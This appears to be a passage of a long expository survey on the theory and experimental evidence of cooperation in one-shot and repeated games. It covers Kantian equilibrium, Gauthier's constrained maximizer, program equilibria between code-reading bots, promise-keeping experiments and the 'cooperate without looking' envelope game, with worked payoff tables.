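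The complaint is stronger against an agent that predicts others will copy it than against one that acts from duty. Suppose A believes that B will copy its choice x with probability κ and will otherwise do y regardless. A's expected payoff is then (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x), which is also the utility of *homo moralis*, so both thresholds are 1/2. But for the superrational agent κ is a belief about B, which may be false, whereas for *homo moralis* it is the weight of a moral consideration. *Homo moralis* can hold to that weight while knowing that B chooses independently. Van Leeuwen and Alger make the same distinction when they note that a false belief about the opponent would enter the first term of the formula, which covers actual payoffs, and not the moral term.

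The two agents respond differently to information about B. If A finds out that B has already defected, *p* and *q* are both 0 and a superrational A defects, while a κ above 1/2 still makes A cooperate. Learning that B runs on quite different software also lowers *p* − *q* but doesn't change κ, so telling agents how similar they are, as researchers have done with language models, should affect only agents that rely on prediction. Superrational cooperation is therefore safer against known defectors, but it requires good evidence that the agents are similar. Cooperation from duty works with any stranger, but a stranger that defects can exploit it.

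### When the agents are not alike

So far A and B have been in identical positions, so they have agreed on what everyone should do. Agents in different positions can disagree, as an invented example shows. Two agents put effort into a joint project, and each receives a benefit equal to their total effort, e₁ + e₂. Effort reduces the first agent's payoff by e₁² and the second's by *c*e₂². If *c* is 1, each would like both to put in an effort of 1. If *c* is 4, the first would still like both to put in 1, but the second would prefer 1/4, so no simple Kantian equilibrium exists. If each acts on its own answer, the first gets a payoff of 0.25, which is less than the 0.375 it would get if both were selfish.

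Roemer's multiplicative Kantian equilibrium deals with such differences by universalizing a proportional change instead of an act. A set of efforts is an equilibrium if no agent would want everyone's effort raised or lowered by the same proportion. An agent tempted to cut its effort by a tenth has to ask whether it would like everyone to cut theirs by a tenth.

In the example, multiplying both efforts by *a* turns the second agent's payoff into *a*(e₁ + e₂) − *a*²*c*e₂². This is highest at *a* = 1 only when the agent's cost, *c*e₂², equals half the total effort. The same condition holds for the first agent, so both have the same cost and payoff.

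| Second agent's *c* | Efforts, selfish play | Payoffs, selfish play | Efforts, Kantian equilibrium | Payoffs, Kantian equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.750, 0.750 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.500, 0.125 | 0.375, 0.563 | 0.750, 0.375 | 0.563, 0.563 |
| 9 | 0.500, 0.056 | 0.306, 0.528 | 0.667, 0.222 | 0.444, 0.444 |

When the agents are alike, both gain from the Kantian rule. When *c* is 4, the first agent gains and the second breaks even. When *c* is 9, the second agent's payoff falls from 0.528 to 0.444. Under selfish play it did little and benefited from the first agent's work, but the Kantian rule makes it quadruple its effort. The outcome is still Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. Roemer proved this for every such equilibrium in which all efforts are positive, provided that each agent's effort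 helps all the others or harms all the others. The second agent would still do better to refuse the rule if refusing let it keep the selfish outcome.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, find the same obstacle where the agents differ in wealth. Each of two agents divides an endowment between private consumption and a public good, and ranks outcomes by the product of the two amounts. They assume that agents can bind themselves to the Kantian rule, so the temptation to break it plays no role. Even so, while the richer agent always gains from scaling contributions up and down together, the poorer agent gains only if the richer agent's endowment is less than 5/4 of the poorer agent's.

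The next difficulty is that the agents could universalize a different choice, scaling their private consumption together instead of their contributions. Both versions treat the agents symmetrically in some respect. With endowments of 8 and 12, the scores are as follows.

| | Poorer agent | Richer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish play | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Universalizing contributions (each gives half) | 40 | 60 |
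| Universalizing consumption (each consumes 5) | 50 | 50 |

The richer agent prefers equal proportional sacrifice, and the poorer one prefers equal consumption. Even if they agree to universalize consumption, the rule fixes only their total consumption at 10, so any feasible division satisfies it. A gift can make universalizing contributions better for both agents than selfish play. If the richer agent hands over one unit before they start, they get 45 and 55, though they still disagree about what to universalize.

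### What counts as doing the same

In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. They set a minimum for each agent's action and let the agents scale only what they do beyond it. With suitable minimums, any efficient outcome in which everyone does something becomes a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. In the joint project with *c* at 9, if the first agent must put in at least 5/12 and the second has no minimum, efforts of 3/4 and 1/6 are an equilibrium. The payoffs are 0.354 and 0.667, and both are higher than under selfish play.

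Sloev and Lianos welcome this result because it lets a society choose a fair outcome without giving up efficiency. It also means that the universalizing rule determines much less of the outcome than it first seemed to. The agents must agree on a baseline before they can apply the rule, and in choosing a baseline they choose who gets what. Two agents that sincerely follow the rule from different baselines may each think the other is shirking.

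Kordonis similarly objects that a multiplicative equilibrium depends on the status quo. In the extreme case, nobody contributes anything. Any multiple of zero is zero, so no agent can gain from scaling everyone's contribution up, and universal inaction is an equilibrium. This is why Roemer's proof requires positive efforts. Kordonis adds that Kant strongly opposed deriving moral rules from experience, while Roemer's agents need to know what everyone is already doing.

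In a 2020 paper on the normative side of Kantian equilibrium, Itai Sher questioned what makes two actions "the same". According to Sloev and Lianos, Roemer accepted that the problem is fundamental and answered that Kantianism presupposes symmetry. That reply defends the theory when agents are in similar positions, as in the payoff table, but concedes a good deal when they are not. Istrate reports that Roemer also recognizes that the theory's connection to Kant is loose. Kant's test concerns the principle behind an act, whereas Roemer's agent asks which action would give it the highest payoff if everyone took it.

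Even identical agents sometimes shouldn't do the same thing. Istrate discusses a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which twenty people may each send in their name, and a person wins a prize only by being the only one to do so. No one wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. If they can't communicate, the best rule for everyone to follow is to send one's name with probability 1/20, which gives each person a chance of about 1.9%. They can do better if they universalize a procedure that includes communication. Each announces a random number, the sum selects one of the twenty, and only that person sends a name, so each has a 5% chance. Without communication, universalizers can also fail when several common plans are equally good. Istrate shows that if each of *k* players picks at random among *r* such plans, the expected payoff can fall by a factor of up to *r* to the power *k* − 1, which is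 4 for three players and two plans.

### Whether people reason this way

Cooperation in a one-shot game is poor evidence of universalizing, since altruism, a dislike of inequality or a habit of cooperating would also produce it. Van Leeuwen and Alger designed an experiment to separate these motives. At Tilburg University, 136 participants each made choices in 18 two-person games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division of money that the other can reject. Participants decided what they would do in both roles, knowing they were equally likely to be assigned either. They also stated what they expected others to do.

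One of the trust games shows how this helps. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player, or can invest. If she invests, the second player either keeps most of the proceeds, which leaves her 10 points and him 90, or gives back enough that both get the same amount, R. Suppose the first player is sure that the second would keep the money. If she cares only about what will actually happen, raising R from 50 to 70 shouldn't affect whether she invests, because she never expects to receive R. But R matters a great deal if she would give back herself and asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Provided that she doesn't mind ending up behind, she invests at R = 50 if her κ is at least 1/3, and at R = 70 if it is at least 1/5.

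Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each participant's κ and their aversions to being behind and to being ahead. After excluding 24 people with extreme estimates, they found a median κ of 0.10, a mean of 0.13 and a maximum of 0.72 among the other 112. When they sorted participants into two or three types, every type showed some Kantian concern, combined with an aversion to one or both kinds of inequality. Adding reciprocity to the model barely changed the estimates of κ.

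These results support the claim that many people universalize to some extent, but not that universalizing secures cooperation. The median κ is a fifth of what cooperation requires in the payoff table. On its own, a κ of 0.10 would lead someone to cooperate only if the other party gained more than ten times what the cooperator gave up. Even with dislike of inequality included, defecting remains more attractive. A person with the median estimate for each motive would value cooperating with a known cooperator at 2 and defecting at about 2.26. A small κ makes more difference where cooperation is a matter of degree. In the joint project with equal costs, each agent's effort is (1 + κ)/2, so a κ of 0.10 raises it from 0.50 to 0.55.

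Miettinen and co-authors had earlier compared how well six utility functions, with motives based on consequences, reciprocity or Kantian morality, explained behaviour in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. They too asked participants what they expected of others. Each participant played only one game, so the data can be used to compare the utility functions but, as van Leeuwen and Alger note, reveal much less about how individuals combine several motives.

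Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger proposed another test, which varies the chance that a person's choice takes effect. Suppose that a choice in the payoff table counts only with probability *r*, and that a fixed action replaces it otherwise. Defecting then gains only *r* on average. People who care only about results should choose as before, because *r* shrinks gains and losses alike. Someone whose moral objection to choosing to defect outweighs any gain below 0.3 would defect when the choice is certain to count, and cooperate once *r* falls below 0.3. *Homo moralis* would not switch, provided that it imagines everyone's choices taking effect with the same probability, because the imagined gain shrinks along with the real loss. A change of choice would therefore point to a duty attached to the act itself, but the test could not distinguish someone who reasons as *homo moralis* from someone who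 cares only about results.

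## Cooperating only with those who would cooperate

A universalizing agent cooperates with strangers in a one-shot game, but if both agents choose at once, it also cooperates with a known defector and ends with nothing. A conditional rule, to cooperate only with those who would cooperate, prevents that loss. An agent following this rule can observe its partner's behavior in a repeated game, but in a one-shot game each agent must be able to predict the other's choice. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that even an agent with no concern for others would choose to follow such a rule.

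### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the action that brings it the most, so it defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates if it expects to do better that way than it would if everyone defected. Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability *c*. Cooperating is then worth 2*c* to A, and mutual defection is worth 1, so a constrained maximizer cooperates when *c* is above 1/2, even though defecting would be worth one unit more.

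In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines the argument that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who have it too, because this brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them. On this argument, it is also rational to act on the disposition once one has it.

The first of these claims depends on how well others can detect an agent's disposition. If nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart, a straightforward maximizer would receive as much cooperation as a constrained one without making the sacrifices that cooperation requires. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

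### How well agents must recognize each other

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in a population whose members meet at random. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*; otherwise both defect. A constrained maximizer that meets a straightforward maximizer mistakes it for a constrained one with probability *q*, in which case it cooperates and the other defects. All other meetings end in mutual defection, which is worth 1.

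A constrained maximizer therefore expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, since it gains 1 when it meets and recognizes its own kind and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer fools it. A straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 2*rq*, since it gains 2 whenever it fools a constrained one. Constraint pays better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, that is, when

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
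|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.1 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/100 | 101 |

Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. In an evenly divided population, constrained maximizers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If only a quarter are constrained, the averages are 1.05 and 1.10. Constrained maximizers do better only when they make up more than a third of the population. The ratio they need also rises with the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. If that payoff were 30 instead of 3, *p*/*q* would have to exceed 30 in an evenly divided population.

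In this model, two constrained maximizers either recognize each other or both fail to. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation, for example when A correctly identifies B as a cooperator and cooperates, but B misjudges A and defects. With the payoffs in the table, these accidents make little difference. If each constrained maximizer independently cooperates with its own kind with probability *a* and with a straightforward maximizer with probability *b*, the condition becomes *a*/*b* > (1 + *r*)/*r*. The condition keeps the same form because cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 2, whether or not the other side cooperates.

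Franssen's main objection is more damaging. He holds that the argument applies only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, not to a population of rational actors who all choose strategically. Gauthier's agent takes *r* as given, but if everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, *r* depends on their choices. If all the others choose to be straightforward maximizers, *r* is zero and A gains nothing by being constrained, however well agents recognize each other. Universal defection is therefore still an equilibrium, as it was in the repeated game.

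### Mimicry

A straightforward maximizer benefits from looking like a constrained one, and better imitation raises *q*. In an evenly divided population with a *p* of 0.9, constrained maximizers no longer do better than straightforward ones once *q* reaches 0.3. Gauthier replied that constrained maximizers have good reason to become better at detecting pretenders. But pretenders also have good reason to improve, and his argument gives no grounds for expecting detection to stay ahead of imitation. Demanding more evidence before cooperating lowers *q*, but it also lowers *p*, because the agent turns away some genuine cooperators. Constrained maximizers need evidence that is harder for a pretender to produce than for a cooperator.

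Poor detection also affects which disposition a self-interested agent would do best to choose. Suppose A knows that B is a bad judge of character. A's disposition then has little influence on what B does, so A gains little by being constrained. An agent that could choose any disposition would do better to cooperate only with partners that can judge its disposition well, and to exploit the rest. This rule is much narrower than the one Gauthier wanted to justify.

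### Acting on the disposition after the other has moved

Derek Parfit imagined a driver whose car breaks down in the desert at night. A stranger stops, and the driver promises a large reward if the stranger takes him home. The driver knows that once he is home, he will have no self-interested reason to pay. He can't deceive anyone, so the stranger sees this too and leaves him there.

The payoff table has the same structure if B moves first and can read A. Both cooperate and get 2 if B sees that A will return cooperation, but both defect and get 1 if B sees that A will defect. A therefore does better if it is disposed to return cooperation. But once B has cooperated, A can get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Gauthier maintained that A still acts rationally if it cooperates, because it acts on a disposition that was rational to acquire.

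Parfit rejected that inference. In another of his cases, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. By the same reasoning, A might be wise to turn itself into an agent that returns cooperation, but that agent would still be irrational to choose 2 when it could have 3.

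The inference also needs a limit. Gauthier asks agents to keep to terms they would have accepted in a bargain that never took place, but an agent would have accepted almost any terms under some circumstances. If someone had offered A a fortune to defect on Tuesdays, A would have agreed, but nobody did, and A has no reason to defect this Tuesday. Defenders of Gauthier have to explain why his imagined bargain binds agents when the Tuesday bargain doesn't.

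The economist Ken Binmore objects that Gauthier assumes people can commit themselves in advance to a way of playing, and that others can tell from their appearance and manner whether they have done so. Binmore calls this the transparent disposition fallacy. Both assumptions are doubtful for people, but a programmer can make both true by fixing a program before the game begins and letting the other side read the code.

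### Players written as programs

The philosopher Peter Danielson took this approach in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote moral and amoral players as short computer programs that could examine each other before choosing. His conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that would cooperate with it. His reciprocal cooperator is more selective and cooperates only if the other program's cooperation depends on its own. With the payoffs in the table, each program in the left-hand column earns the following.

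| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator never earns less than the conditional cooperator, and it earns more against unconditional cooperators by exploiting them. An agent choosing a program for its own gain would therefore have no reason to prefer the conditional cooperator. Taken to its conclusion, Gauthier's argument supports cooperating with partners that would retaliate and exploiting those that would not.

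Conditional cooperation is also circular, because what A does depends on what B will do, which depends on what A will do. If A and B are programs and each decides by running the other, neither ever finishes.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided the circle in 2004 by having programs compare their code. Each owner submits a program, and each program reads the other's code and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different one. A program that later writers call CliqueBot forms such an equilibrium with a copy of itself. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that an owner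 who switches to any other program will face defection, and so can get at most 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

Two purely self-interested owners can therefore secure cooperation in a single round. Each owner's choice of program affects what the other program does, so neither owner holds the false beliefs about their own influence that critics attribute to superrational agents.

But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. So are lopsided pairs like the one in the repeated game, in which A defects a third of the time and B always cooperates. To sustain such an equilibrium, each program only has to defect whenever the other's code differs from the expected text. Readable code makes agreements enforceable, but the owners still have to settle on one.

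CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two copies that differ only in a code comment. They behave identically, but each defects against the other because the text differs. Programmers working separately would almost never produce identical text, even if they both wanted their programs to cooperate with any cooperator.

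### Programs that cooperate with different programs

More robust programs check what the other program will do instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used mathematical proof to do this. Duclaux and colleagues describe a later version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

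Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both copies cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both copies cooperate. Each copy finds that proof and cooperates. Because programs can search only so far, the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* supplies.

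Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it, and cooperates if the simulated program does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without simulating and the rest copy it, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets 1.2 on average, while the simulating program gets 0.9. Always defecting is still worse than mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, as long as ε is below 1/2.

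The method works less well with larger groups. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow without end.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that looks for proofs and a program that runs simulations can also form a cooperative equilibrium with each other. They need not share code, or even a way of reasoning, because each responds only to what the other will do. Their owners' motives don't matter either. One owner may believe that cooperators deserve cooperation, while the other has only calculated that a conditional program earns more. They can still cooperate if their conduct is compatible and each side can verify this.

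However, not all conditional rules are compatible. A more trusting program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. What happens when it meets DupocBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it with what they call a transposition argument. For two programs with the same limit on proof length, an argument of this kind starts by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect", which turns each program into the other. A short proof that CupodBot cooperates therefore exists if and only if a short proof that DupocBot defects exists. If both existed, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, making both proofs false. So neither exists, and each program falls back on its default. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while the more trusting CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

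DupocBot's caution also makes it defect against a sincere cooperator whose code is too complicated for it to prove anything about. In practice, code is often hidden. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent may be able to question a deployed AI model without seeing its internal parameters, or may know only which company made it. They therefore study programs that receive a probability estimate of what the other program is, which is Gauthier's translucency applied to programs instead of people. This setup becomes Tennenholtz's game if the estimate is always certain and correct, and the ordinary one-shot dilemma if it contains no information. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain.

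### Promises between strangers

Agents that can't read each other can still apply a conditional rule to strangers by exchanging promises, since each can promise to cooperate only if the other promises too. If both would rather give up one unit than break their word, both cooperate in the payoff table. But making a promise requires no sacrifice, so an agent that doesn't mind breaking promises will make one as well. Promises therefore help only if enough of the agents that make them keep them.

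Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this with students in California who played a game once with anonymous partners. The first player could opt out, which gave each player $5, or opt in. If the first player opted in, the second either kept $14 and left the first with nothing, or took $10 and rolled a die that gave the first player $12 unless it came up 1. A first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had refused to roll or had rolled a 1. In some sessions, the second player could send the first a written message beforehand. In other sessions, opting out paid each player $7.

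| | Second players who chose to roll | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for opting out, no messages | 44% | 20% |
| $5 for opting out, messages | 67% | 50% |
| $7 for opting out, no messages | 25% | 8% |
| $7 for opting out, messages | 49% | 31% |

Messages from the first player to the second had no such effect. In the two treatments where second players could write, 79% of those who promised or said they would roll did so, compared with 33% of the others. A constrained maximizer facing the payoff table cooperates only if the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, so rates like these would lead it to cooperate with people who promised and defect on people who didn't. People who already meant to roll may have been more likely to promise, so the difference doesn't show that promising changed anyone's behaviour. Comparing sessions with and without messages gives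 better evidence of an effect.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind version of the experiment, designed to test whether people had kept their promises because of outside influence or concern for their reputation. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Duty or fear of disappointing others

Charness and Dufwenberg explained their results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expect. Let τ be the second player's guess of the probability that the first player assigned to a roll. Since a roll is worth $10 on average to the first player, refusing lets that player down by 10τ dollars. A second player with sensitivity to guilt γ rolls when 14 − 10γτ < 10, or when γτ > 0.4. On this account, a promise works by raising τ. As the theory predicts, τ was higher among second players who rolled than among those who refused.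 But those who rolled may have already intended to, and assumed that first players could predict this.

A sense of duty would explain promise-keeping equally well. To separate the two motives, Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, let 192 students in Germany chat in pairs before a similar game. He then randomly picked one student in each pair to choose whether to roll, and gave half of these choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners didn't know whether they had been switched. So a new partner who had received someone else's promise expected about as much as an original partner did. If choosers cared only about what their partners expected, they should have treated both alike.

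Among choosers who had promised to roll, 73% did so for the person they had promised, but only 54% did so for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. The choosers' beliefs about what their partners expected did not differ significantly between the two cases. When the new partner had received no promise, 52% rolled. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word for its own sake. The effect is fairly modest, though, since about half of the choosers rolled for a new partner they had promised nothing, and more than a quarter of those still paired with the person they had promised broke their word.

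Expectations may still matter to someone who has made a promise, a possibility that Vanberg's design did not test. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied expectations without separating the person who promised from the recipient. After the message, a random device set the chance that the promise could be kept at either 5/6 or 1/6, and both players learned which. Only the player who had promised then learned whether keeping it was possible. When it was, players were more likely to keep their promises if the odds had been good and the other player had therefore expected more. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly under half of the participants were unaffected by guilt. They suggest that people mind disappointing expectations mainly when their own promise supports those expectations, which also fits Vanberg's results.

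People also seem to expect promises to bind only those who make them. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, used Vanberg's game but told participants that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had received a promise rated their chances of a roll at 0.74 when a switch was unlikely and 0.55 when it was likely. For people who had received no promise, this made almost no difference (0.42 and 0.41). The mix of motives may also vary between groups. In an experiment reported in *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2024) found that men were more averse to guilt, while moral commitment motivated more of women's choices.

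The form of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a fixed promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. Stating a promise was therefore not enough on its own to produce the effect of the earlier promises.

Duty and guilt aversion lead to cooperation under different conditions in the payoff table. A defection always lowers the other side's payoff by 2, so if B thinks that A expected cooperation with probability τ, B lets A down by 2τ. B gains 1 by defecting, so guilt alone makes B cooperate only if 2γτ > 1. If γ is 1, B keeps a promise only if it thinks A considered this more likely than not. A's distrust is then self-fulfilling if B knows about it. An agent that keeps its word from duty cooperates even with a partner that expected to be cheated, provided that its own penalty for breaking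 its word is greater than the 1 it would gain by defecting.

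## Whether refusing to calculate makes a better partner

An agent that keeps its word only while the gain from breaking it is small makes a risky partner, because others can seldom see how large that gain is. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) think this is why people trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. They argue that an agent can attract cooperation by not finding out how much it would gain by defecting, and they use a model called the envelope game to work out when this succeeds.

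### The envelope game

Agent A and its partner B meet repeatedly, and each round has four steps.

1. Chance sets the temptation, which is what A would get by defecting in this round. It is low with probability *p* and high otherwise. A note of its size goes into a sealed envelope.
2. A opens the envelope or leaves it shut.
3. A cooperates or defects.
4. B, having seen whether A looked and what A did, stays or leaves. If B stays, another round follows with probability δ.

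In each round of cooperation, A gains *a* and B gains *b*. If A defects, A gains the temptation, which is always more than *a*, and B loses *d*.

Suppose B leaves any partner that looks. Once A has opened the envelope it will lose B whatever it does next, so it may as well defect. The most it can expect from looking is therefore the average temptation, collected once. If it never looks and never defects, it gets *a* in every round, which is worth *a*/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

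*a*/(1 − δ) ≥ the average temptation.

If B leaves only after a defection, A can look without penalty and wait for a good day to defect. It will then cooperate in every round only when

*a*/(1 − δ) ≥ the high temptation.

Refusing to look therefore matters when the relationship is worth more than the average temptation but less than the high one. B must also have a reason to avoid agents that look. It has one if (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pb*, because B then loses on average by dealing with an agent that cooperates only when the temptation is low.

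Suppose cooperation pays each side 1 a round and δ is 0.8, so steady cooperation is worth 5. The temptation is 2 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise, which averages 3.8. A cooperates if it does not look, because 5 is more than 3.8, but if it looks, it defects when the temptation is 20. B's loss from a defection must be more than nine times its gain from a round of cooperation, so let it be 10. The total payoffs are below, with A's first.

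| | B leaves if A looks | B leaves only after a defection | B always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| A looks and always cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| A looks and cooperates only when the temptation is 2 | 2.9, −0.1 | 10.4, −0.4 | 2.9, −0.1 |
| A always defects | 3.8, −10 | 3.8, −10 | 3.8, −10 |

If B tolerates looking, A does best by looking and can expect 10.4, which leaves B worse off. If B leaves agents that look, A does best by keeping the envelope shut, and both get 5. With these temptations, B's response to looking matters for any δ between about 0.74 and 0.95. Below that range A defects without looking, and above it A cooperates even when it sees the 20. There is also always an equilibrium in which A defects and B leaves.

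B gains nothing directly from a policy of leaving when A looks, since an A that cooperates without looking brings it 5 either way. Hoffman and colleagues answer that the policy benefits B as soon as there is even a small chance that A will look. That holds if the agents that look are the ones that would defect, but when an agent looks and would still cooperate, B gets 1 by leaving instead of 5 by staying. In their simulations of populations that learn or evolve from random mixtures of strategies, some populations settled on cooperation without looking, but only where enough partners left agents that looked. In the worked case, about 72% of partners had to do so.

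### What the agent must not look at

The envelope contains only A's own gain. Hoffman and colleagues say that people want politicians to consider the deaths a war would cause, but not the votes it would win them. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* reports evidence from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that also distinguishes attention to one's own gain from attention to the effects on others. Participants who looked more at the other player's payoffs cooperated more, and changing the screen layout changed both where people looked and how often they cooperated. An agent that ignored all consequences would lose the cooperative benefit of attending to the other player's payoffs.

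Some evidence suggests that large temptations sway people who can see them. In *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, Burton-Chellew and West (2012) found that game show contestants, who often played for very large sums, cooperated less when the stakes were larger.

Hoffman and colleagues also use the model to explain cooperation between people who will never meet again. In this variant, looking tells A how likely another round is. People may have learned to help without checking whether the favor can be returned, so that others can rely on them even when it can't. The explanation works only if defections are harmful enough, and in the prisoner's dilemma used so far they are not. Suppose that game lasts five rounds on average and A checks whether each round is the last. A cooperates until the final round and then defects, so B gets 8 on average,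 compared with 5 from mutual defection. B therefore does better by keeping A as a partner, even though A checks.

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to agents who meet only once. In that case, not looking at the payoffs is not enough to make a self-interested agent cooperate. It still cooperates only if its average payoff from cooperating is at least as high as from defecting, which is never true in the prisoner's dilemma.

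Refusing to calculate can also harm people outside the relationship. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that upholding taboos on weighing certain values, such as life, against others helps people seem trustworthy. They conclude that laws based on such taboos, such as the ban on euthanasia, leave society worse off, because advocates gain trust by supporting laws that harm everyone else.

### Helpers who do not ask the price

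The experiments have to test three things separately: whether people put more trust in partners who cooperate without calculating, whether those partners are more trustworthy, and whether the extra trust increases cooperation.

*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. In one, participants could find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants considered the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators also proved more trustworthy.

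In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first design with 1,306 pairs of people in Britain. One member of each pair, the helper, had 10 pence and could spend part of it to give 15 pence to someone whom another player had cheated. The helper knew only that this would cost between 0 and 10 pence, but could check the exact cost (always 5 pence) for free. The other member, the observer, then decided how much of a separate 10 pence to send to the helper. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the helper chose what share to return. Half of the observers could base their decision on whether the helper had checked.

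Checking fell from 78% when it was hidden to 69% when observers could respond to it. The table shows how much observers sent, what share they got back, and what this would mean for an observer who sent a pound.

| First player's conduct | Share of endowment sent | Share returned | Return on £1 sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking | 63.4% | 48.7% | £1.46 |
| Helped after checking | 60.6% | 43.5% | £1.31 |
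| Refused after checking | 29.8% | 21.3% | £0.64 |
| Refused without checking | 28.8% | 15.7% | £0.47 |

People who helped without checking the cost were clearly more trustworthy than helpers who checked it, by about five percentage points. The evidence that observers trusted them more is weaker. The gap in trust was 2.8 points in the full sample, which was not statistically significant, although a Bayesian analysis gave it some support. Among participants who had understood the instructions well, the gap was 5.6 points and significant. Whether someone had helped at all mattered about ten times as much to observers as whether they had checked the cost.

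The last column shows that an observer in this experiment made a good profit by trusting helpers who had looked, so refusing to deal with them would have been a mistake. In the envelope game, by contrast, B loses on average by dealing with an agent that looks.

The extra trust could have increased cooperation only slightly. Each penny sent became three, so sending another 2.8% of the endowment would have made a pair about half a penny richer. The experiment did not test whether letting people observe each other's decisions raised joint earnings overall.

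Engeler and Raihani also studied people who could pay to punish the cheat. Participants again checked the cost less often when observers could respond to whether they had checked (54% compared with 67%). Observers did not reward them for this and, if anything, sent slightly more to punishers who had checked. People may therefore try to impress others by not calculating, even when this doesn't work.

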